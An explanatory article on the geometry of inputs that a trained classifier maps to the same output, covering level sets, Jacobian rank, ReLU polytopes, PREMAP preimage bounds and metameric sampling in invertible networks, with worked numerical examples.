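# Invariance sets and level sets: which inputs a trained classifier maps to the same output

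## Sets of inputs that a classifier treats as the same

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers in question here are neural networks: chains of simple functions, called layers, whose many coefficients a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples. The invariance set of an input is the set of all inputs to which the trained network gives the same output as it gives to that one. Write F for the network and x for the chosen input, and the set is

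{ x* : F(x*) = F(x) }.

For example, each image in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. A network that classifies these images returns ten numbers, one for each digit. Ten numbers cannot distinguish everything that 784 numbers can, so many images must share each output, and we would like to know which ones.

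Two inputs match if the classifier gives them the same output. Matching is an equivalence relation: every input matches itself; if x matches y, then y matches x; and if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z. Any equivalence relation divides its space into sets that do not overlap. Suppose the invariance sets of x and y share a point z. Then F(x) = F(z) = F(y), so every input that matches x also matches y, and the two sets are identical. Each input belongs to its own invariance set, so together the sets cover the whole input space, including images of pure static that the classifier would never be given in practice.

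The literature has not settled on a name for the set of inputs that a classifier maps to the same output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call it a "pre-image" in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, while Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026) use "fiber" and "invariant set" in *Show Me What You Don't Know*. "Invariant set" can mislead readers who know the term from dynamical systems theory, where it means a region that a moving point never leaves once inside.

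### Which output?

The definition has a gap in it: a network produces many intermediate results on the way to its answer, and any of them can serve as "the output". The last layer of a classifier produces logits, raw scores z₁, …, z_C, one for each of the C classes. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities,

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C)),

and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Before the logits come the hidden layers, whose values (their activations) no user normally sees.

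Jacobsen and colleagues define a separate set for each of three choices: inputs with the same activations at a given layer, inputs with the same logits, and inputs with the same label. With the probabilities put in their place, the sets form a nested chain:

same hidden layer ⊂ same logits ⊂ same probabilities ⊂ same label.

Each set lies inside the next because the network computes each quantity only from the one before it, so two images that agree at a hidden layer also agree at every later step. In a network with connections that skip layers, "hidden layer" must mean everything the network passes forward at that depth, or the first inclusion can fail. One copy of the paper in circulation prints the last inclusion backwards, with the label set inside the logit set. That cannot be right, because two images of a 7 can both get the right label with different logits.

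Converting logits to probabilities loses very little information. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by e^c, which cancels, so logits of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give identical probabilities. Nothing else is lost, because log p_k − log p_j = z_k − z_j, so the probabilities determine all the differences between logits. Converting to a label loses much more information. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 0) give the same label, although its probability is about 0.67 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second.

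An experiment with current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shows how much the choice of what counts as the output matters in practice. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three such models computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects and asked whether a certain object was there. The models had to answer in one word, which carries a single bit. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple linear predictors, to recover facts about the scene from different stages of the computation. From the best hidden layer, the probes recovered almost everything with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question never mentioned. The two highest logits, in effect those for "yes" and "no", mainly carried information about things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. When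 given more of the top logits, the probes could again recover details that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the material and size of a sphere when the question had asked only about a blue one.

If a probe can read the sphere's material off a representation, then scenes with a metal sphere and scenes with a rubber one must mostly lie in different invariance sets for that representation. A failed linear probe does not show that two images lie in the same set, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly. The claim that a model "cannot tell two images apart" is incomplete without the name of an output, because the same pair may share a label and differ in every hidden layer.

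### Level sets and the gradient

When the output is a single number that varies smoothly with the input, calculus describes the local shape of the set of inputs that share an output. Let g be such a function of d input variables, for example the probability a network gives to one class. The level set of g at the value c is the set of points where g equals c, like a contour line on a map, and the superlevel set is the set of points where g is at least c. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions in its theory of image classifiers, with c as the model's confidence in a class.

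The central fact concerns the gradient ∇g, the list of partial derivatives of g, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Take any differentiable curve γ(t) that stays inside the level set. Along it g never changes:

g(γ(t)) = c for all t.

Differentiate both sides with respect to t. The right side gives zero, and the chain rule turns the left side into a dot product:

∇g(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0.

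So the velocity γ′(t) is perpendicular to the gradient. Since this holds for any such curve, the gradient is perpendicular to the level set. Most attacks that try to change a classifier's answer with a tiny alteration move the input along the gradient, while a search for inputs with the same output has to move at right angles to it.

In d dimensions there are d − 1 independent directions at right angles to a given vector, which suggests that the level set has dimension d − 1. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that this is true if g is continuously differentiable and the level set is regular, meaning that the gradient is nonzero at every one of its points. At each point, at least one component of the gradient is then nonzero, so near that point one can solve g = c for the corresponding coordinate in terms of the other d − 1, which remain free.

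A two-input example illustrates this and is small enough to check by hand. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂². The level set g = 4 is an ellipse that extends 2 from the origin along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (√2, √2/2) lies on it, since 2 + 4 · ½ = 4. The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂), which equals (2√2, 4√2) at this point. The vector (2, −1) is tangent to the ellipse there because its dot product with the gradient is 4√2 − 4√2 = 0.

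Tangent directions keep the output constant only to first order. A step of t times (2, −1) from the point gives

g = (√2 + 2t)² + 4(√2/2 − t)² = 4 + 8t².

The terms in t cancel but the term in t² remains, so at t = 0.1 the value rises from 4 to 4.08. A step of the same length along the gradient raises it to about 5.58. Following a level set over a long distance therefore requires taking small steps or correcting the drift after each one.

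The level set through the origin, where g = 0, is a single point because x₁² + 4x₂² = 0 has only one solution. Its dimension is therefore 0 instead of 1. The dimension rule does not apply here because the gradient at the origin is (0, 0), so the level set is not regular. For smooth enough functions, such exceptions are rare in the sense that the values c whose level sets contain a point of zero gradient have total length zero on the number line. But many networks are not this smooth. ReLU networks are piecewise linear and can have flat pieces on which the gradient is zero everywhere and a level set has full dimension.

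### Several outputs at once

A classifier with ten logits imposes ten equations instead of one. The partial derivatives now fill a matrix, the Jacobian J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The chain-rule argument goes through row by row and gives

J γ′(t) = 0

for any curve along which no output changes. The directions that satisfy this equation are the null directions: to first order, a step along one of them changes no output. By a standard result of linear algebra there are d − rank J independent ones, where the rank counts how many rows are truly independent of each other. Rousselot and colleagues give the resulting formula for the set's dimension,

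dim(set) = d − rank J,

on the assumption that the model is regular. The assumption matters. It is enough that the rank stays constant in a neighbourhood of the point, and the origin of the ellipse example shows what happens otherwise. The Jacobian there is the row (0, 0), with rank 0, so the formula would predict a set of dimension 2. The true dimension is 0, because the rank jumps to 1 as soon as one leaves the origin.

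The formula does not depend on how well the network was trained or on what kind of network it is. In *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, Bradshaw (2026) uses a counting argument to make the same point about rotations and other transformations of an input, instead of arbitrary edits. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional family. If a smooth model predicts one number for a molecule, then at a typical molecule and orientation at least a two-dimensional family of rotations leaves that number unchanged, even if the model has learned nothing about rotational symmetry.

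The same paper distinguishes changes that preserve the output at one particular input from changes that preserve it at every input. If the first layer of a network multiplies the input by a matrix W, then adding any vector v with Wv = 0 preserves the output at every input. Bradshaw also claims that the two kinds of change coincide for ReLU networks, so that these vectors are the only changes that preserve the output. This is too strong, because even when zero is the only such v, a continuous function from a space of two or more dimensions to a single number must repeat some of its values. The invariance set of a point is in general much larger than the set of changes that preserve the output at every input, and it curves differently from one point to the next.

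### The count for handwritten digits

For MNIST the numbers are easy to work out, provided that the Jacobian of the ten logits has full rank, that is, rank 10.

| What two images must share | Independent equations | Dimension of the set |
|---|---|---|
| All ten logits | 10 | 774 |
| All ten probabilities | 9 | 775 |
| The label | 0 | 784 |

The second row has one fewer equation because adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the set gains one dimension. The third row has no equations because a label depends on inequalities between logits. If the logit for 7 is larger than all the others by some margin, it will still be the largest after any small enough change to the pixels, so all images in a small ball around the original share its label. These regions have the full dimension of the input space, and only the boundaries between them have lower dimension.

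The level set of one class's confidence has dimension 783, but it does not fit into the chain of nested sets because it can contain images with different predicted labels. For example, two images can both get a probability of 0.3 for "7" while the classifier labels one as 7 and the other as 1. This cannot happen when the probability is above one half, because no other class can then have a higher one.

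The imbalance is greater for larger images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. For a network that sorts such photographs into 1,000 classes, holding all the logits fixed still leaves 149,528 dimensions in which the input can vary.

Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, describe a network as a sequence of smooth maps. They measure the distance between two inputs by how much the output changes along a path between them (a pullback metric), so inputs at distance zero from each other form a class and all get the same output. Collapsing each class to a single point leaves a smooth space. For MNIST with a ten-dimensional output, this space has ten dimensions, which contain all the differences between images that can affect the output. The other 774 input dimensions lie inside the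 classes.

The set's dimension, 774, does not determine how far the set extends from the starting image or whether it is connected. It also does not determine whether the set contains anything besides the original that a person would recognise as a digit.

### Exact sets and computed sets

In practice, researchers treat an input x* as having the same output as x if F(x*) lies within a chosen tolerance ε of F(x). They almost never require exact equality. Rousselot and colleagues note that, for a continuous output, limited numerical accuracy and imperfect convergence make it generally impossible to produce a new input whose output matches the target exactly. They measure the difference by the squared distance between the two outputs.

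When outputs only have to match within a tolerance ε, the relation between inputs is no longer an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 1, for example, an output of 0 matches 0.8 and 0.8 matches 1.6, but 0 does not match 1.6. The inputs therefore no longer divide into separate bins, and one has to specify which input the others must match. The tolerance also gives the set a thickness that depends on the function's slope. In the ellipse example, a tolerance of 0.08 admits points up to roughly 0.013 to either side of the curve at (√2, √2/2), where the function is steep. At the origin, the same tolerance expands the single point into a patch that extends 0.28 along the first axis. Where the function is nearly flat, a small mismatch in output is therefore weak evidence that an input is close to the exact set.

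The same mismatch can mean different things for two models, because the scale of their outputs may differ. Rousselot and colleagues therefore compare the mismatch of an artificial image with that of the nearest real image in the dataset. If the artificial image matches better, it can reveal something about the model that the dataset could not.

Rounding produces the opposite error, making different outputs look equal. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead of one logit over the other. For m = 18 the true value is about 0.999999985, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, because e^(−18) is too small to change the result when added to 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold for this rounding at a lead of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit and 5.5 in the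 16-bit format bf16. With more than two classes, the same formula holds if m is the lead over all the other classes combined. For example, logits of 9, −9 and −9 are past the 32-bit threshold.

The exact sigmoid never reaches 1, so its level set at 1 is empty. The computed sigmoid rounds to 1 for every input with a large enough lead, so its level set there has full dimension. Training can produce leads this large. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, mostly on modular arithmetic. They found that without regularisation (a penalty or other restraint on the coefficients), training kept scaling up the logits after the networks classified every training example correctly. The predictions stayed the same while the probabilities rose until they rounded to 1.

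Barron and colleagues show that rounding also distorts gradients. Past the threshold, standard software rounds the gradient of the training loss to zero for the leading logit but not for the others. The computed gradient then points in a wrong direction, so a search that tries to stay at right angles to it will also move in a wrong direction. Comparing logits avoids the false matches, and Barron and colleagues give a rearranged formula that keeps the small terms.

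Many digital images must give exactly the same logits. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized images, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, while ten 32-bit logits can take at most 2³²⁰ values, about 10⁹⁶. On average, then, more than 10¹⁷⁹⁰ images share each vector of logits. But this argument gives no way to find two of them, and hardly any of these images would show anything recognizable.

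### What the sets are good for

Much interpretability research looks for what a trained network represents. Rousselot and colleagues argue that it is just as important to find out what the network does not encode. Two inputs in the same invariance set differ only in ways that don't affect the output, so a varied collection of them shows what the network ignores. Test accuracy cannot show this, because two networks may give the same label to every test image and still group the rest of the input space quite differently.

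A classifier should ignore many differences between inputs. A digit moved two pixels to the left is still the same digit, so ideally a network would give both images the same logits. This invariance becomes a problem when the network also gives those logits to an image that a person would label differently. Jacobsen and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of the better-known failure in which a change that wouldn't matter to any person flips the label. The same network can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones.

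The dimension of an invariance set doesn't show what a network has learned. An untrained network with random coefficients and a full-rank Jacobian has invariance sets of dimension 774, and so does a very good trained one. Researchers have to examine which inputs the sets contain, especially near realistic images. They can't list them all, because a grid with only ten values along each of the 774 free directions would have 10⁷⁷⁴ points. Instead, they have to enclose the set in a simpler shape, move along it from a known starting point, or draw samples from it.

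## Small ReLU networks: bounding the set with polytopes

An invariance set is easiest to enclose in simple shapes when it has flat sides, as it does in a ReLU network. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the whole network computes Tx + t for an input x, where the matrix T and the vector t are fixed.

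*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys what follows from this structure. It defines a linear region as a set of inputs that activate the same units. As long as the units before it don't switch, whether a unit is active depends on a linear inequality in x. Each linear region is therefore a polyhedron, the set of solutions of finitely many linear inequalities. A bounded polyhedron is a polytope. Where two regions meet, their formulas give the same output because the network is continuous.

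Inside one linear region, the inputs with a given output y are the solutions of Tx + t = y. They form a flat piece, possibly empty, and the invariance set is the union of these pieces over all the regions. A piece that passes through the interior of its region has dimension d − rank T, as in the general formula. If T is zero, as happens, for instance, wherever all the units of one layer are inactive, the output is constant on the region and the piece is the whole region, with dimension d. More generally, the rank of T cannot exceed the number of active units in any layer, a limit that Huchette and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. An invariance set of a digit classifier therefore has more than 774 dimensions wherever some hidden layer has fewer than ten active units.

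### An example with two units

The function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The signs of x₁ and x₂ determine which units are active, so the linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Quadrant | Formula for f | Points where f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | ray down from (1, 0) |
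| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ − 1 | ray left from (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | none |

The level set at 0 is a segment with a ray attached to each end, so it is one-dimensional. The level set at −1 is the lower-left quadrant, which is two-dimensional and contains, for example, both (−1, −1) and (−50, −3). The gradient is zero throughout the quadrant's interior, so it gives a gradient-based search no information about which direction leads out.

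Four regions are easy to list, but larger networks have far more. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit switches along one hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. With n units and d inputs, the hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, min(d, n))

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Three units over two inputs make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and twenty units make at most 211.

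Adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces. Huchette and colleagues give a one-input example in which a layer of four units folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself four times. A stack of L such layers has 4^L linear pieces, each covering every output from 0 to 1, so every output strictly between 0 and 1 comes from exactly 4^L inputs. With ten layers, or forty units, that is 1,048,576 inputs.

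### Polytopes of colliding images

In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) used this geometry to find large families of images that a trained network barely distinguishes. They say two images collide if both produce the same activations at some layer, and therefore the same output.

Suppose that a target image gives the units of a layer the sums z₁, …, z_N. Another image collides with it at this layer exactly when two conditions hold:

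- each unit with a positive sum for the target has the same sum for the other image;
- each remaining unit has a sum of zero or less.

The ReLU function permits this slack because it turns every negative sum into zero, so the next layer's input doesn't depend on how negative the sum was. If the layer has d inputs and the target activates k of its units, the k equations leave at least d − k free dimensions. The inequalities then restrict the solutions to a convex polyhedron.

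The collisions that Li and colleagues attribute to the ReLU function also arise because the network's first layer has fewer units than inputs. Their MNIST network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units each. Even if an image activated all 256 units of the first layer, the input could still vary in 528 dimensions without changing that layer's output. The ReLU adds to this freedom by replacing an equation with an inequality for each inactive unit, and it makes collisions possible even in layers with as many units as inputs. A later paper, *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (2022), extends the work from approximate to exact collisions.

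To find corners of the polytope, Li and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a starting image. They picked one unit that was inactive for the target and pushed its sum as far below zero as possible, while penalising any change in the active units and keeping the sums of the other inactive units close to zero. Picking a different unit led to a different corner. The collisions are approximate because these penalties do not enforce the conditions exactly.

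At the first hidden layer, both conditions are linear in the pixels, so any weighted average of colliding images also collides, and five colliding images can serve as the corners of a set containing infinitely many. For one image of a 7, Li and colleagues found two sets of five corners, one by starting from the 7 itself and the other from a different image. They drew 2,000 random weighted averages from each set. The network classified all of them as a 7 with a reported confidence of 1.0, although the corners in the second set clearly did not show a 7.

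Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, at its first fully connected layer. VGG-16 again gave all 2,000 samples from each polytope the target's label, with average confidences between 0.963 and 0.996. The images at the corners were 12 to 24 per cent as far apart as two typical photographs, but they looked much alike because people hardly notice fine-grained differences between pixels. To get visible differences, the researchers restricted the search to images assembled from patches of real photographs. Starting from a photograph of a church, they found a polytope whose images VGG-16 labelled as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80.

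The evidence is stronger for shared labels than for shared activations, because the sampling test checked only the label and the confidence, which can round to 1.0 for quite different logits. In VGG-16, many layers lie between the pixels and the layer in question, so the sums at that layer are not linear in the pixels. An average of two colliding images therefore need not collide, and the samples are the only evidence for the claim.

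Li and colleagues also argue that more training data cannot remove the polytopes, because they follow from the architecture. They are right that the polytopes will exist regardless, but training still affects how large the polytopes are and which images they contain. A polytope containing only slightly noisy 7s would be harmless.

### Inner and outer bounds

The search for collisions finds part of a set but proves nothing about the images between the corners, and it does not show how much of the set it missed. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by bounding a set of inputs with two unions of polytopes, an inner one that provably lies within the set and an outer one that provably contains it.

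The user first chooses a box of inputs and writes the condition on the output as linear inequalities. A classifier with four logits assigns class 1 if y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0, and the inputs that satisfy these inequalities form the decision region of class 1. A superlevel set needs only one inequality. In each linear region the inequalities are linear in x too, so the decision region is also a union of polyhedra. Whether these polyhedra form a connected set depends partly on the width of the layers.

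Two inequalities per logit can describe an invariance set by keeping each logit within a tolerance ε of its target. When ε = 0, the set usually has zero volume. PREMAP measures its success by volume, so it suits decision regions and superlevel sets better than exact invariance sets.

The two-unit example is small enough to work through by hand. The square [−1, 2]² has area 9. The points in it that fail the condition f ≥ 0 fill three unit squares and a triangle of area 0.5, so the true set has area 5.5.

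**Bounding each ReLU.** PREMAP computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the sum z of each unit over the whole box. If u ≤ 0 the unit is always inactive, and if l ≥ 0 it is always active, so in both cases its output is exactly linear. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and PREMAP puts one straight line below the bend and one above it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, the sums are simply x₁ and x₂, so l = −1 and u = 2. With α = 1, each unit satisfies

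x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3.

**Building the polytopes.** PREMAP combines these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, into one linear function below f and one above it. Here the result is

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ f(x₁, x₂) ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + 2)/3 − 1.

f is at least zero wherever the lower function is, so the inner polytope is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which has area 4.5 inside the square. The upper function is at least zero wherever f is, so the outer polytope is x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1/2, with area 7.875.

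**Measuring coverage.** Exact volumes take a lot of computation in many dimensions, so PREMAP estimates them from random points in the box. A polytope's estimated volume is the share of points that fall in it, times the volume of the box. PREMAP estimates the true set's volume the same way, running the same points through the network to find which ones are in the set. Coverage is the polytope's volume divided by the true set's, here 4.5/5.5 = 0.82 for the inner polytope and 7.875/5.5 = 1.43 for the outer one. With 10,000 points, the estimate of the true area would typically be off by about 0.04.

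PREMAP also uses the samples to choose the slopes. It adjusts them by gradient descent to make the inner polytope as large as possible, and it counts points with a smooth function because a plain count would not change with tiny adjustments. In the example, slopes of 1 are best. Slopes of 0 would give the condition −1 ≥ 0, which no point satisfies.

**Splitting the box.** PREMAP then picks the part of the box with the largest gap between the polytope and the true set, and cuts it in two. It can halve the range of one input or cut where an unstable unit switches. Cutting at x₁ = 0, where the first unit switches, makes that unit linear on both sides. In the left part, f is ReLU(x₂) − 1, and the inner bound x₂ ≥ 1 covers all of the true set there, with area 1. In the right part, the inner bound is still x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which covers 4.0 of the true set's area of 4.5. The total inner area rises to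 5.0. Cutting the right part at x₂ = 0 makes the second unit linear there as well, and the inner area reaches 5.5.

| Cuts so far | Inner area | Inner coverage | Outer area | Outer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 0.82 | 7.875 | 1.43 |
| x₁ = 0 | 5.0 | 0.91 | 6.75 | 1.23 |
| also x₂ = 0 in the right part | 5.5 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.09 |
| also x₂ = 0 in the left part | 5.5 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 1.00 |

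The outer bound needs one more cut because it starts as x₂ ≥ 1/2 in the left part, which is too loose. PREMAP stops when it reaches a target coverage set by the user. Zhang and colleagues used targets of 0.90 for the inner bound and 1.10 for the outer bound on their smallest tasks. With those targets, PREMAP would stop in this example after one cut for the inner bound and two for the outer. If a user interrupts it earlier, the polytopes are still valid but fit less tightly.

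### How PREMAP performed

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP mostly on small networks for control tasks. In the parking task, the network maps a position in a two-by-two square to one of four parking lots. In collision avoidance, the networks output advice to a pilot on whether to climb or descend. The other three tasks are balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander), and getting an aircraft to rejoin its leader (Dubinsrejoin). The table gives the results for the inner bound. The parking and collision-avoidance results are averages over several runs, and the other three are for the largest box tested.

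| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.945 | 1.1 s |
| Collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 0.751 | 76.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 0.750 | 589.9 s |

An older method that computes the set exactly took about 3,175 seconds on the parking task and 6,363 seconds on collision avoidance, and it could not handle the larger networks. It needed an average of 13 polytopes for parking and 131 for collision avoidance. PREMAP was at least several hundred times faster, but it left out 5 to 10 per cent of the set.

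The exact method is slow because it has to find every linear region that contains part of the set. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) state in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work on PREMAP, that the exact method's running time grows exponentially with the number of units. The parking network, with one layer of 20 units, has at most 211 linear regions. A network with six layers of 100 units has 2⁶⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of active and inactive units, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these probably match no input, but an exact method still needs a way to rule them out. PREMAP avoids enumerating linear regions because one polytope can extend across many of them, as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 does in the example.

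Zhang and colleagues also applied PREMAP to an MNIST classifier of this size, with six hidden layers of 100 units. They took one image, allowed each pixel to change by a small amount, and looked for the part of the resulting box of images that keeps the correct label, rather than trying to bound all the images that the network labels as, say, a 7. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.06, two polytopes covered the whole box in about three seconds. At 0.09, PREMAP needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75 per cent of the correctly labelled part. Because the box has 784 dimensions, even increasing the allowed change from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies its volume by about 10⁵².

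When Zhang and colleagues let a small patch of pixels take any values, PREMAP's coverage fell sharply as the patch grew. For a 7 by 7 patch in the corner of the image, it reached 86 per cent coverage in six seconds. With one more row of pixels, it reached only 21 per cent after 11 minutes. In the centre of the image, coverage was complete for a 3 by 3 patch but only 43 per cent for a 4 by 4 patch. They suggest that central pixels influence the output more and so leave more units unstable.

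On a box with changes of up to 0.04, PREMAP reached 100 per cent coverage in three seconds with two polytopes, whereas a leading verification program could not determine within its five-minute limit whether the label was constant. However, PREMAP's coverage is estimated from random points. The label is guaranteed inside the polytopes, but the points could easily miss a sliver outside them that contains adversarial examples, so the result is not a robustness certificate for the whole box.

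### The 2025 version

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present an improved version, PREMAP2, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. The original cuts at the unit that divides the sample points most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 favours units whose straight-line bounds fit badly, because a cut can improve those bounds the most. It also uses each cut to tighten the limits on other units, and it draws new sample points when a part of the box has too few left. PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals for the volumes, and with 2,000 sample points most of these intervals are less than one percentage point wide.

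PREMAP2's advantage on Cartpole is much smaller when the original cuts the inputs. Björklund and colleagues made both versions cut at units, although they note that cutting the inputs may suit this task better. In their comparison, the original reached an inner coverage of 0.27 in ten minutes and PREMAP2 reached 0.78 in 21 seconds. Zhang and colleagues had earlier run the original with input cuts and reached 0.755 in 31 seconds. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP2 had reached 0.47 when its ten minutes ran out, while the original with input cuts had reached 0.75 in about three minutes on the same range of inputs.

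The improvement matters more for images, where cutting the inputs is impractical because a single cut along each of 784 dimensions would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels on photographs of traffic signs and aimed for an inner coverage of 0.90 within ten minutes. For a fully connected network with three layers of 300 units, PREMAP2 succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and the original in 50 per cent. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, the figures were 70 and 36 per cent. The convolutional network has fewer coefficients but is harder to bound, because its first layer alone has 28,800 activations that may need a cut.

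These sets can show which parts of an image the classifier relies on. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4-by-4 patch across a photograph of a speed-limit sign and estimated the share of all possible patches at each position that would leave the label unchanged. The share was slightly lower near the digit 5, which distinguishes this sign from other speed limits. They then trained a classifier on composite images with a traffic sign in one quarter and unrelated photographs in the other three. On average over the test images, all the positions where a patch could change the label lay in the quarter with the sign, but in about a fifth of the images they found no such position. They estimated these shares by sampling, so the polytopes' guarantees do not apply to them.

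Even with the largest of these patches, only 108 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image can change. The polytopes therefore describe a thin slice of the decision region around one known photograph and contain no picture of a different scene. Björklund and colleagues name larger convolutional networks and transformers as future work.

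## Invertible image classifiers: new content, identical logits

PREMAP2's polytopes stay close to one known photograph, so they cannot show whether an invariance set also contains pictures of something else. Jacobsen and colleagues studied this question in 2018 using image classifiers that can run backwards. These networks are bijective, meaning that each input has its own code and every possible code corresponds to an input. For such a network, one can write down the whole set of inputs that share a vector of logits.

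### A classifier that runs backwards

Many bijective networks consist of coupling blocks. A coupling block splits its input into two parts, u and w, and changes only one of them:

(u, w) → (u, w + t(u)).

The function t can be any neural network. Because the block leaves u unchanged, one can undo the block by recomputing t(u) and subtracting it. The next block changes u instead. Affine blocks also multiply w by a nonzero factor that depends on u. No block discards anything, so the final code has as many numbers as the input.

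An ordinary classifier computes its logits from the last hidden layer with a linear map. Jacobsen and colleagues left out this map and used C numbers of the final code directly as the logits for the C classes. They called the result a fully invertible RevNet. The other d − C numbers are the nuisance variables, which have no influence on the classifier's answer. Let F stand for the map from an image to its full code, and z_s for the logits of an image x. The invariance set of x is then

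{ F⁻¹(z_s, v) : v is any list of d − C numbers }.

Each choice of v gives a different input with the same logits, and no other inputs have those logits. For example, the coupling block (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + x₂², x₂) changes only the first number. If the first output is the logit and the second is the nuisance variable v, the inputs with logit 1 are the points (1 − v², v), which form a parabola through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, 2). With coupling blocks, an invariance set is always a continuously deformed copy of a flat space, as the parabola is of a line. It is therefore in one piece, has no holes and extends to infinity, so it includes points with pixel values outside the range an image file can store.

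### Metameric sampling

Most values of v give nothing recognisable. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore took v from a second image, a procedure they called metameric sampling:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join the two into one code and run the network backwards.

In the parabola example, let A be (1, 0), with logit 1, and B be (5, 2), with logit 9. The joint code is (1, 2), which the inverse maps to (−3, 2), a point with A's logit and B's second coordinate. The term "metamer" comes from perception research, where it refers to physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. Later researchers showed metamers of networks to people.

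In the first test, an artificial task, the network classified points in a high-dimensional space by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100 per cent accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues then found that, in the plane through a data point and one of its metamers, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, which they trained on the nuisance variables alone, did not have this fault. The nuisance variables therefore held information about the class that the first classifier was not using.

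A classifier can have a perfect score and still have this fault. The squares of the first half of the coordinates add up to about 0.5 on the inner sphere and about 50 on the outer one, so a classifier that uses only that half will almost never err on random points. But enlarging the other half of an inner-sphere point's coordinates until its distance from the origin is 10 moves it to the outer sphere, and the classifier still gives it the inner label.

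Jacobsen and colleagues then turned to MNIST and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ImageNet network misclassified 29.5 per cent of the validation photographs, an error rate comparable to that of ordinary networks of moderate size at the time. On both datasets, the metamers looked like image B, which had supplied the nuisance variables, but all their logits matched those of image A. Almost any picture could therefore be paired with almost any vector of logits.

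They also attacked ResNet-152, which is not invertible. They used gradients to adjust one photograph's pixels until its logits approximately matched those of a different photograph. The adjusted photograph kept its visible content, so non-bijective networks can also produce nearly the same logits for images with different content.

### One image, two kinds of error

Jacobsen and colleagues call x* an invariance-based adversarial example for x if two conditions hold:

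- x* and x produce the same activations at a chosen layer;
- an oracle, in practice a person, assigns them to different classes.

In the more familiar perturbation-based adversarial examples, x* lies within a small distance ε of x, and the classifier's label for x* differs from the oracle's.

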